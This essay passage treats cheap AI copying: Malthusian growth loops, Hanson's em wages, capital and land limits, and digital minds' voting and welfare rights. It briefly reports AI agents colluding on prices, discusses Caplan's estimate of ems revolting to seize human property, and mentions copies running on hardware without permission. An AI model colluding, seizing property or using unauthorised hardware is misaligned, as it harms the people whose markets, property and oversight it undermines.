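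A short calculation shows how powerful this loop would be. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, so that output grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, N. Suppose also that all the extra output goes to support extra people, as in the Malthusian trap. Then

dN/dt = kN²

where k is a constant that measures how much each person's ideas add to growth. Ordinary exponential growth would have N on the right instead of N². A population that grows by a steady 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years. If the loop is running and growth starts at 1 per cent, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third twelve and a half. After 100 years the formula gives an infinite population, so something must run out before then.

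Karnofsky thinks this kind of acceleration fits the last 5,000 years of economic data reasonably well, though he notes the point is disputed. Over the last few hundred years, however, growth has been roughly constant. He attributes the change to the demographic transition, when higher output stopped leading to more children. It then made people richer but did not increase the number of people looking for new ideas. In the formula, N stops responding to output. If N is constant, output grows at a constant rate, and if N falls, growth slows. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accordingly expect slow growth to be one of the main economic consequences of low fertility.

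The Duplicator is a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks in. Karnofsky asks what would happen if it existed and each copy cost something to make but was a normal adult with the original's memories. It would remove shortages of rare talent. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, could run the experiments she has no time for, while others took up physics or computer science. The larger effect would be to restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more people. The world economy has been doubling every few decades, and Karnofsky thinks that with a Duplicator it could double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits.

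He gives an example in which 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year. Making one duplicate takes 10 units, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5 per cent. The table follows these numbers for twenty years, assuming that ideas stay proportional to the population. The second column leaves out the ideas, so productivity never rises. In the last column, each person uses one unit a year to stay alive, which the example omits.

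| Year | Duplicates but no new ideas | Duplicates and new ideas | The same, with living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 146 | 151 | 103 |
| 10 | 236 | 302 | 123 |
| 15 | 380 | 1,085 | 181 |
| 20 | 612 | 1.3 million | 403 |

The new ideas make little difference in the first ten years but an enormous difference after fifteen. Living costs delay the population explosion but do not prevent it. In the last column, the population passes a million in year 28. The first decade alone is not enough to predict what happens later to any of these populations.

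The result depends heavily on the assumption that ideas stay equally easy to find. Karnofsky accepts that they may get harder to find, in which case growth accelerates only if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. Copies might also be less inventive than the same number of different people, because similar agents often make the same choice. A thousand copies of one scientist can divide up a list of experiments, but they may all overlook the same possibility.

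For AI copies, the loop also depends on hardware. A better idea supports more copies only when somebody uses it to make chips cheaper, generate more power or run the model on less of both. New software can spread in a day, but a chip factory takes years to build. Karnofsky (2021) argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people could design better processors entirely by computer and direct robots to mine the metals and build the machines. That would close the loop if robots could do nearly all of the physical work. Until they can, the need for human workers and the time it takes to build things will slow it down. AI copies could therefore speed up research a great deal well before they could rapidly increase their own numbers.

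### Whether low fertility will last

The fall in human birth rates is the best evidence that prosperity does not have to lead to overcrowding. One reply is that the fall may be temporary. Some groups, often strictly religious ones, still have large families. If their children do too, these groups will make up a growing share of the population until the average birth rate rises again and the Malthusian trap returns.

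Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has 4.2 children per woman and doubles every generation, while the other 99 per cent has about 1.6 and shrinks by a quarter. If a generation lasts 30 years, the total falls for 120 years, to a little less than half its original size, and then starts to rise. After 150 years the high-fertility group is the majority, and the population is soon growing almost as fast as that group.

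This conclusion depends on the children staying in the group and keeping its habits. If half of them left in each generation and had small families like everyone else, the group would not grow. It would still become a larger share of a shrinking population, but it could not make the total grow again. Large families could also become less common within the group, as they have nearly everywhere else. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and territories and found that 219 had downward fertility trends of their own, none of which showed signs of levelling off. They expect that probably only very religious societies will sustain 1.8 children per woman, which is still below replacement, although they accept that changes in the make-up of the population could alter this outcome.

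In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) studied how many children women have over their lifetimes. Wherever this number has fallen low, it has not gone back up, and they conclude that low fertility is likely to persist. Their evidence covers a few generations at most, so it can't rule out a recovery that takes 120 years. But such a recovery is speculative, and a lot could change in the meantime.

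The same argument is much stronger for AI copies, as the earlier example of fast and slow copiers suggests, because an exact copy keeps the original's tendencies, while a child can reject its parents' way of life. A generation of copies may also last hours instead of 30 years.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Malthus's mechanism requires a surplus to turn into additional individuals, which happens more readily with AI copies than it ever did with people. After a good harvest, a couple might marry a year earlier, whereas an owner whose copies earn more than they cost can start another the same afternoon. The incentives also point in opposite directions. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, argues that modernity has made a third child more expensive, and nothing in an economy automatically pushes the birth rate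 back up to 2.1 children per woman. The market does encourage copying, because somebody has a reason to make another copy as long as it is profitable.

The supply of resources for AI systems is less like the one Malthus described. He expected food production to increase by fixed amounts, but the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If owners added copies no faster than new chips came into use, the number of copies could grow very quickly without reducing the computing power available to each. This could not continue forever, and competing owners might add copies faster than new chips became available.

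The growth of an AI population would also be much easier to stop. Copies do not have to grow up, so their number would stop rising as soon as the copying stopped. The human population would keep rising for decades even if every couple had only enough children to replace itself from tomorrow, because the large generations born when fertility was high are still having children. The UN Population Division attributes 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this youthful age structure.

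An operator can even reduce the number of running copies without destroying any. If electricity becomes expensive, a company can save half of its copies to disk, switch them off and restart them a week later with their notes intact. Humans can't be paused this way. In Malthus's theory, hunger and disease bring an excessive population back into line with its resources, whereas an operator can do this with a scheduling program. The program has no effect on copies that run on somebody else's hardware without permission.

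Operators can also create copies for a single task. Karnofsky imagines digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different solutions to a problem, keep the version that did best and copy it many times. Such a population might rise a hundredfold in the morning and fall back by evening, so yearly birth and death rates would be of little use for predicting its size. It could also grow without warning. Demographers can count today's children to estimate the number of parents twenty years from now, but a company with saved weights and a new data centre could go from running no copies to running a million in a day.

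## How free copying would affect wages and the human share of income

A worker's wage depends partly on how hard the worker is to replace. If anyone could copy a skilled AI system in an hour, employers wouldn't need to pay much more for its work than the cost of running another copy, and people doing the same work would have to accept about the same rate. Robin Hanson developed this argument for brain emulations, which he called uploads in 1994 and "ems" in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. It applies equally to any AI system that does a job as well as a person. The survey *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes such systems as "synthetic labor", which never tires and can work in many places at once. The argument covers only wages, but people also have income from property, and free copying would tend to increase that income.

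### The lawyer who copies herself

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her job, savings or spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, so there is a lowest income she would accept for the copy. The copy wouldn't need savings, because it could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

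A copy of an upload can do any legal work that a human lawyer can, and Hanson assumes that nobody forbids copying. Uploads and their lenders then keep making copies as long as a lawyer earns more than the lowest income that any capable upload will accept. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so pay falls close to that level. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves for so little pay, the few who agreed could fill all the vacancies. Hanson expects a large fraction of contract lawyers to end up as copies of one person.

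An uploaded person might still want some comforts. Hanson thinks that selection would gradually remove these wants, because uploads who accept less can afford more copies. An AI system that wants nothing for itself would start at a wage that covers only the cost of running it. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage of an em, his term for an upload, would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

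The writer Damien Broderick objected that the outcome must depend on the hardware, since an upload might need a supercomputer or only something like a grain of sand. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: overpopulation*, Hanson (1998) replied that the hardware would change the number of uploads and perhaps their speed, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. That is true for uploads, but the effect on human workers depends almost entirely on the cost of the hardware, because nobody will make a copy to replace a human lawyer if running it costs more than she earns.

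### Output, wages and profits

Economists often describe an economy's output with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output and A is productivity. K is the capital that workers use, such as buildings and machines, leaving out the copies' own hardware. L is the number of workers, human and copied, and a is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

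w = (1−a)·A·(K/L)^a

With capital K fixed, each additional worker lowers the wage w, because every worker then has less capital to work with. Owners of capital receive the fraction a of output, and workers receive the rest.

If a copy costs c to run, people make copies until w has fallen to c. Putting c in place of w and solving for L gives

L = K·((1−a)·A/c)^(1/a)

If a is 1/3, a common estimate, then 1/a is 3, so halving c multiplies the number of workers by 2³, or eight. Output grows by a factor of 8^(2/3), or four. The owners still get a third of output, so their income also quadruples, while the wage halves. The table shows an imaginary economy with 100 human workers, in which copies cost as much as people at first and then become cheaper.

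| | Copy costs 2 | Copy costs 1 | Copy costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copies | 0 | 700 | 6,300 |
| Output | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Owners' income | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total human wages | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Human wages as a share of output | 67% | 8% | 1% |

Human and AI workers together still receive two thirds of output in every column, but nearly all of it goes to the AI copies, which spend it to keep running.

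The effect on each person depends on how much capital they own. The income of someone who lives entirely on wages falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5. If they also own an average share of the capital, their income rises from 3 to 5 and then to 16.5. When wages first halve, total income rises for anyone who owns more than a third of the average share.

Many people own much less than that. The poorer half of American households hold roughly 2.5 per cent of household wealth, about a twentieth of the average each. The income of a person with that much would fall from 2.05 to 1.20, or about 40 per cent, and would not exceed its original level until the cost of a copy had halved three times.

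Hanson therefore advises people to own assets other than their ability to work. He suggests mutual funds and real estate, and even selling a fraction of one's future wages in exchange for other assets. After a conversation with him in 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that they both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, while humans would go on consuming far more than that. One of Caplan's readers asked about the people who own nothing. In the example above, the owners gain 300 at the first halving and human workers lose 100, so transferring a third of the gain would make up for the loss, but market forces alone would not bring about that transfer.

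### Bostrom's chapter and the fate of the horse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from uploads to all digital workers in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, lists his assumptions: cheap substitutes for people arrive quickly, there is little regulation, and the law protects property well. Human workers then earn about what the substitutes cost, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and all income goes to capital. Bostrom counts the digital workers as capital because somebody owns them, whereas the table counts them among the workers, who keep two thirds. If people owned the copies in the table, the copies' wages would go to their owners, who would spend most of the money on hardware and power.

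Bostrom also considers who supports new minds. If each mind receives resources from a common pool when it is created, the minds that multiply fastest take more and more of the pool until the population has used it up. If parents have to support their offspring from their own resources, a family that multiplies makes only itself poorer.

Humans could end up poor in this world even though they started out owning it. Bostrom suggests that most might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the medicine and entertainment of their time. Katja Grace doubts this in *Superintelligence 18*, where she argues that people would do quite well if they had some investments, protected most of them from theft and fraud, and did not have too many children. The two views are compatible in theory, since a fortune divided among enough descendants leaves each of them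 poor. But at today's low birth rates, Grace's doubt seems reasonable for at least the first few generations.

For centuries, better carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and their numbers grew. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson expects the same sequence for people. While computers do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

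The horses are a good counterexample to the claim that two centuries of rising wages prove wages must keep rising. They also help answer a subtler argument, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than others would. Even a person who is worse than an AI system at every job has a comparative advantage in some job, and both sides gain if they specialise and trade. Matthew Barnett accepts this in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), but points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the person will earn. A draft horse in 1950 could still pull a cart, but that work was worth less than the cost of feeding the horse.

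Suppose a copy costs a dollar an hour and can write 100 reports or check 20 contracts in that time, while a person can write one report or check two contracts. The person's comparative advantage is in checking contracts. If there are only a few copies and they are all busy writing valuable reports, the person may be well paid for checking contracts. But if anyone can start another copy for a dollar an hour, checking a contract costs 5 cents, and the person earns 10 cents an hour.

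The comparison with horses holds only for pay. Horses had no savings, could not buy shares in the tractor companies and could not vote, and their owners decided how many were bred. Their position was therefore closest to that of a person who has only labour to sell and whom nobody else will support. The comparison is a poor guide to what would happen to people with pensions, houses or a government that answers to them.

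### Work that copies cannot take over

Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on copies being able to do the whole job. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to an AI system only if compute and human review together cost no more than having a person do the work. If the task takes a person an hour at wage w, and the AI system needs q dollars of compute and a fraction v of an hour of review, the AI system is cheaper when w is above q/(1−v). For example, with 3 dollars of compute and fifteen minutes of review, the firm switches to AI once the wage is above 4 dollars an hour.

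The time people spend reviewing AI work could greatly affect wages. Suppose compute becomes almost free, but a task that once took a person an hour still needs six minutes of human review. An hour of human work then completes ten tasks instead of one. If competition between firms keeps prices close to costs, an hour's pay buys about ten times as much as before, however many copies there are. If copies can do the reviewing too, the wage falls to the cost of a copy. Wages might therefore rise while AI systems still need a little human review, then fall when a slight improvement removes that need.

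Free copying could also affect different workers' wages differently. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whom AI can replace and those whose work it makes more valuable. As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers, those workers' wage equals the price of AI. Workers whom AI complements in making final goods see their pay rise with total output. With free copying, however, they would become replaceable once a single system learned their skills.

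Customers may also prefer a human for some jobs even when a machine performs just as well. In a passage reprinted by Afflictor, Bostrom compares this to paying more for handmade goods, and mentions human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, is more optimistic. Listening to a doctor describe her work, he thought she was really a therapist, friend and motivational coach, and that a machine would not replace her. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and employ many others as what he calls personal servants.

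Cowen's servants could earn good money. In the last column of the table, the owners have an income of 1,600. If they spent an eighth of it on work that only people can do, each of the 100 human workers would earn 2, the same as before there were any copies. If the owners spent only a fiftieth, each worker would earn 0.32, which is less than a copy earns. The result depends on the owners' tastes, which are hard to predict. People already happily buy factory-made furniture and recorded music, so the owners may spend little on human work.

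In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which compute can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people because compute has more important uses. Fortune (2026) accordingly reported that most human work might never be automated because it isn't important enough to replace.

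Workers who keep their jobs may still earn less, though. In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If a system needs one chip for an hour to do an hour of bookkeeping, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more for that hour than it costs to rent the chip. At the A100 rents given earlier, this would be 1 to 2 dollars. But chips that could replace bookkeepers would rent for much more than that until factories had made enough of them. So the bookkeeper's wage depends on how scarce chips are, even if no chip is ever used for bookkeeping.

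Restrepo also concludes that labour's share of total income approaches zero. This share can fall even if wages do not. If total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 10,000, labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Restrepo still expects wages in some occupations to fall, gradually where a shortage of compute had been holding automation back, and suddenly where a system that could do the work had not yet existed. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) regard this analysis of how wages adjust as an important extension of his model.

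### Whether capital could keep up

The table also assumes that copies multiply while other capital stays fixed. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while. Compute can grow quickly, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting. If the number of workers suddenly grew, they would have to share the same factories, roads and laboratories.

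The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied the short-run and long-run effects of this process. In their basic model, as in the table, human and machine workers are interchangeable and are counted together as one total. Each additional machine worker raises output by the amount of its wage. It also lowers the pay of existing workers, and the owners of capital gain exactly what those workers lose. But if capital is as easy to build as machine workers, this gain encourages people to build more of it, and human wages may not fall. In the wage formula, w depends on K/L, so it stays the same if capital grows as fast as the number of workers.

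Cheaper copies would still lower wages somewhat. Suppose a copy's only cost is its hardware, investors can choose freely between this hardware and other capital, and both wear out at the same rate. Investors then buy each until a dollar spent on either earns the same return. With a at 1/3, halving the price of the hardware lowers the wage by about 21 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent in the table. A 26 per cent rise in productivity would offset this, and a large population of digital researchers might well produce one. The table is therefore a better guide to the effects of sudden copying than of gradual copying.

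Investors might not build the capital that human workers use, though. A company that can make money from a data centre full of copies may stop buying tools, offices and vehicles for human staff. Total capital then grows while the capital that people work with shrinks, and human wages can fall even if nothing else in the economy is scarce.

#### Land and energy

Korinek and Stiglitz think the outcome eventually depends on resources that stay scarce however much people invest. As machine workers multiply, they compete with people for land and energy. The prices of both rise, real wages fall, and the owners of the scarce resources collect the gains. People earn less and also pay more for food and housing. The human population would decline even without starvation if many couples felt they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

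Whether this takes decades or millennia depends on how important the scarce resources are. Barnett adds land to the formula as a third factor. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of output, other capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while the amount of land stays fixed, the wage falls by only about 21 per cent. Both would have to grow ten-billion-fold for the wage to fall to a tenth of its original level. In the earlier example, where all capital was fixed, a thousandfold increase in workers was enough.

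The real limit would probably come much earlier because the formula keeps land's share of output at a tenth however crowded the world becomes. A copy needs some minimum of power and cooling, and once these run short, the share of income spent on them could rise steeply. Even so, the calculation suggests that a shortage of factories and equipment is the more likely cause of a rapid fall in wages, and that a shortage of land matters mostly in the long run.

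Technological progress can offset the scarcity of land for a long time, as it has since about 1800, but Barnett argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding copies would lower wages again. If the population were only human, wages that fell below subsistence would eventually return to it, as Malthus described. But copies that need less than a person could live on those wages, so their numbers wouldn't fall and wages would stay low.

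Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His formula has no dates in it, so these numbers are his own judgment, including his view that regulation or a preference for human workers might keep wages up. Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land, so more compute does not push wages down towards zero. Much of the difference between the two economists comes from this assumption about land.

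#### How fast the em economy could grow

Hanson expects capital to grow very fast. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that the economy doubles every month. He bases this partly on a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. He calculates that if the other half took ten times as long to make, the printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and any essential task that ems turn out to be bad at. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

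Caplan is surely right that a printer is a poor model of an economy, but his bottlenecks do not necessarily help human workers. They help most when the bottleneck is a job that only people can do. If bottlenecks mostly delay chip factories, there will be fewer copies and people will keep their wages for longer. But if they delay housing, roads and power lines while copies fill the existing data centres, wages will fall further than they would in Hanson's fast-growing economy.

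### Owners who hold copies back

The owner of a skilled AI system doesn't have to make as many copies as the market could absorb. The owner could charge far more than a copy costs to make, as sellers of popular software do. In 1994, Hanson thought that some families of uploads would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could recover the cost of training. But he expected this to fail wherever enough independent uploads could do the work.

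The wage formula gives an estimate of how far owners could raise wages by limiting copying. If a single company owned every copy in the economy and chose the most profitable number, with capital fixed and a at 1/3, it would stop copying when the wage was about 50 per cent above the running cost. A higher wage would not increase its profit, because employers would hire far fewer copies. With n equal competitors, each choosing its own number of copies, the wage would be 1/(1 − 1/(3n)) times the running cost. It would be 20 per cent above cost with two companies, about 3 per cent with ten and about 1 per cent with thirty-three.

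Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, asks whether wages "somewhat close" to subsistence means 50 per cent above it or 1 per cent. On these assumptions, a monopoly would produce the 50 per cent margin, and a market with thirty-three sellers would produce the 1 per cent margin. The margin could be larger in a narrow profession where employers have no good alternative. Copies might also collude on prices, as Anthropic's agents did. Even under a monopoly, however, human workers would earn much less than they do now if copies were very cheap to run. For example, if running a copy cost 1 dollar an hour, a wage 50 per cent higher would be 1.50 dollars.

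### Whether people could keep what they own

If wages collapse, a person's living standard depends on property and on what other people are willing to share. Hanson is optimistic that people would keep their property. He argues that they start out owning everything, so they could become the retirees of the new economy. Workers today could take everything from retirees but don't, because they rely on the same laws and banks, have parents and friends among the retired, and expect to be old themselves one day. In 1994 he compared a revolt by uploads to short people rising up to kill all the tall ones. The short people would have to wonder whom the next revolt would target. To keep the peace, he recommended letting uploads live, work and trade among humans instead of segregating them or treating them as property.

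If this works, people could become very rich while receiving a shrinking share of world income. In an economy that doubled every month, as in *The Age of Em*, 1,000 dollars that grew at the same rate would be worth about 4 million after a year. If people spent some of their returns, so that their wealth grew by 90 per cent a month while the economy's grew by 100, they would be about 2,200 times as rich after a year, but their share of total wealth would have fallen by almost half. Hanson described a family in this position in 1994 as "rich but marginalized". Caplan objects to the word "marginalized", writing that nobody would apply it to subsistence farmers who owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets.

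Caplan nevertheless thinks that Hanson's own assumptions make the owners' position very dangerous. Ems run so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year. This implies roughly a hundred generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39 per cent. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every generation, but it could fall or rise over time. It could fall because a legal system that has lasted fifty generations may be harder to overturn than a new one, or rise because the system might look more and more absurd to ems who have never met a human.

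Caplan himself doesn't expect the revolt. He thinks employers would copy the most docile, humble workaholics they could find, and that these ems would never threaten anyone. His objection weakens Hanson's comparison of ems with ordinary people, which is part of the reason to hope for a shared legal system. It also means that the safety of human property would depend on how well employers can recognise docility.

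People can lose their wealth without any revolt. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that in a competitive AI economy, humans would not by default be able to live as rentiers while contributing little or nothing. Something similar happened to English landowners after the 1870s. Nobody confiscated their estates, but cheap American grain lowered farm rents, and much of the new wealth went to people who owned other things. Human investors in an economy run by faster and better-informed AI systems would have to keep choosing the right assets or find an honest adviser. A fund that owned a small piece of every company would protect them against bad choices, but not against fraud or a change in the law.

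Korinek, as quoted in Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, thinks an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. In it, AI systems would buy and sell for their own purposes and could outbid people for scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a rule that would forbid people to sell their land and other scarce resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human reservation. Without the rule, many people would sell, because the systems could earn more from the resources and so would offer prices that were hard to refuse. A single allotment of land would be enough because land lasts, but people use energy up, so they would need a permanent right to a certain amount every year or an income that rose with its price.

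## Votes, welfare and the right to make copies

A rule that reserves land and energy for people is easy to defend morally if AI copies are only machines, but harder if some copies can suffer or want things for themselves, because it then takes resources from beings whose interests may count. A being has moral status when its interests matter for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has it or ever could. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, but say only that the answer isn't obvious for present AI systems. Others hold that no computer program can be conscious. Even people who are unsure have a reason to work out what would follow if AI systems had moral status, because copying could quickly turn one mind with a modest claim on society into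 a million such minds.

### How digital minds could gain more from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible, because a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could really have this property. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and avoid the word "monster", which such minds might find offensive.

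"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could gain more than people do, starting with how fast these minds can multiply. They would probably also be cheaper to run. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, which would benefit an existing mind rather than add a new one.

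Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Boredom and satiety limit human enjoyment, but designers could leave them out. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as many. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst human pain, though it could also have worse pains.

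On another theory, a good life consists of getting what one wants. Designers could then create a mind that wants only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. They might also give it extremely strong desires, although there is no agreed way to compare the strength of desires between minds. If a good life consists of knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind might have more of these because it need not get tired or distracted. Human-sized minds may not produce the most well-being from a given amount of resources. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, a great many tiny minds would produce the most, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

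Some of these possibilities are much less convincing than others. Few people would say that the mind with the wish about stars has a wonderful life. Shulman and Bostrom reply that with so many routes, at least one is likely to work. Low running costs are the hardest to dismiss, since they matter on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status. Fast copying is a different kind of advantage, because each of a million copies with ordinary wants is no better than a person at using resources. Shulman and Bostrom's claim is strong only when the benefits are added together, so someone who thinks that many small benefits cannot outweigh one large loss could resist it.

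Rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid the problem. Most other moral views let people keep their possessions even if somebody else would benefit more from them. But many people who hold those views also believe that the state should pay benefits without discrimination, that adults should have equal votes, and that people may decide how many children to have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these principles are enough to put existing people's share at risk.

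### One citizen and a million copies

Suppose a country of a million citizens pays each of them $10,000 a year from a fixed budget of $10 billion. One citizen, an uploaded person, makes a million copies of herself. If every copy has an equal claim, the payment falls to $5,000, and she and her copies receive half the budget. To keep paying everyone $10,000, the country would need another $10 billion a year.

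If a copy costs 100 dollars a year to run, the public payment can cover that cost until it falls below 100 dollars. Copying could therefore continue until the country had 100 million claimants. Everyone, including the people who need food and housing, would then get 100 dollars a year. Paying according to benefit would favour the copies even more, because 10,000 dollars can support one person or run a hundred copies for a year.

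The copies would also decide elections. If they all vote as the original does, she controls 1,000,001 votes and everybody else has 999,999. In a race with a margin of five thousand votes, she would need only about five thousand copies. She would also need them only briefly. A million copies could exist for an hour on polling day for 1 to 2 million dollars, since a suitable chip costs 1 to 2 dollars an hour to rent, if she could find enough chips. A company could do the same with minds it had trained to support its candidate. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce reliable supporters of any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

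The law professor Ryan Calo had already named this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) imagines a machine that claims to be self-aware, and nobody can prove it wrong. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation one of the basic civil rights, and it can procreate only by copying itself. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress and later to vote. Calo asks whether we should take away the right to copy or the right to vote. He said in his 2018 *Keynote Address* that granting both would let somebody vote many times.

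Steady human population growth would eventually cause the same conflict, but human societies would have centuries to notice and change their rules. If AI systems could copy themselves, a public income would need rules on reproduction almost from the start.

### Ways to divide rights among copies

A special rule for digital minds that can copy themselves need not rest on prejudice against machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for human beings in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict how often they did it, since otherwise the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. The comparison supports having some rule but does not show what that rule should be.

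One option is to give rights to each original. The uploaded citizen and her million copies would share one vote and one public income, and they would decide how to use both. Everyone else would keep 10,000 dollars and an undiluted vote. This works well on the day of copying, when the copies agree about nearly everything. Twenty years later they may have different jobs, friends and politics, and most of them will have no real say in how the group votes. Letting copies leave and receive a full vote would lead people to make copies for that purpose, but a copy that can never leave has lost an equal vote for life because of how it came into existence. A company could also alter a model slightly and present the result as a new original, so the law would need a test for how different a mind has to be to count as one.

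Rights could instead divide when an AI is copied, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for votes. Each of the 1,000,001 members would then own an equal fraction of a vote. The family would gain no voting power by copying, and members who came to disagree could vote differently. This seems the best of the options for elections. It works badly for a basic income, because each member would receive about one cent a year. Somebody else would have to support the copies, and a copy left without support would suffer for its creator's decision.

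Delaying a copy's right to vote would make it more expensive to create votes by copying. If a copy had to run for 18 years before it could vote, each vote would cost 158,000 to 315,000 dollars at today's rents, instead of a dollar or two. At 100 dollars a year, it would cost only 1,800 dollars, so the protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper. Lawmakers would also have to define which years count. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience 18 years in less than a week, and a copy could be stored on a disk for 18 calendar years at almost no cost. Calo raises a similar puzzle about an AI system seeking the US presidency, which has a minimum age of 35.

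Giving copies no rights would completely protect the budget and the electorate, but it would allow an owner to torture a million conscious minds. A law could instead give copies some rights without full citizenship. Votes and shares of a fixed budget lose value as more people hold them, but a million copies can all have a right not to be tortured without weakening anyone else's, apart from the cost of enforcement. Children and foreign residents already have many protections without a vote.

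Bostrom and Shulman accept that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if the copies had the same moral status as other minds. Otherwise, people could win elections by making copies illegally. The limit would be unfair to the copies, who would lose influence because of somebody else's crime, but the state could still protect their welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian should find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, humans would still be a hundred times as rich as they are now. The harder problem is making the compromise last when humans are a tiny minority and digital minds can think faster. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of contented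 digital minds who want to preserve it.

### Whether vast numbers of poor lives would be good

If nobody limited copying and incomes fell to subsistence, there might be trillions of digital minds with just enough to stay switched on. In an online exchange, Hanson and the researcher Stuart Armstrong disagreed about whether to welcome this. Hanson suggested that Armstrong must think most animals and most people in history had lives not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would rather their lives had been better than more numerous. He wanted a future with more freedom and fun. He said he would eagerly accept a future without mathematicians, or without any copy of himself, if that avoided a world of little choice and constant death.

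When asked to compare his scenario with life now, Hanson said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. The table shows how such an addition rates under three views in population ethics, the study of how to value different possible populations. The welfare scores are invented, and zero marks a life only just worth living.

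| | 8 billion people at 80 | The same people plus 1 trillion ems at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 640 billion | 5,640 billion |
| Average welfare | 80 | 5.6 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 10 | 560 billion | −4,440 billion |

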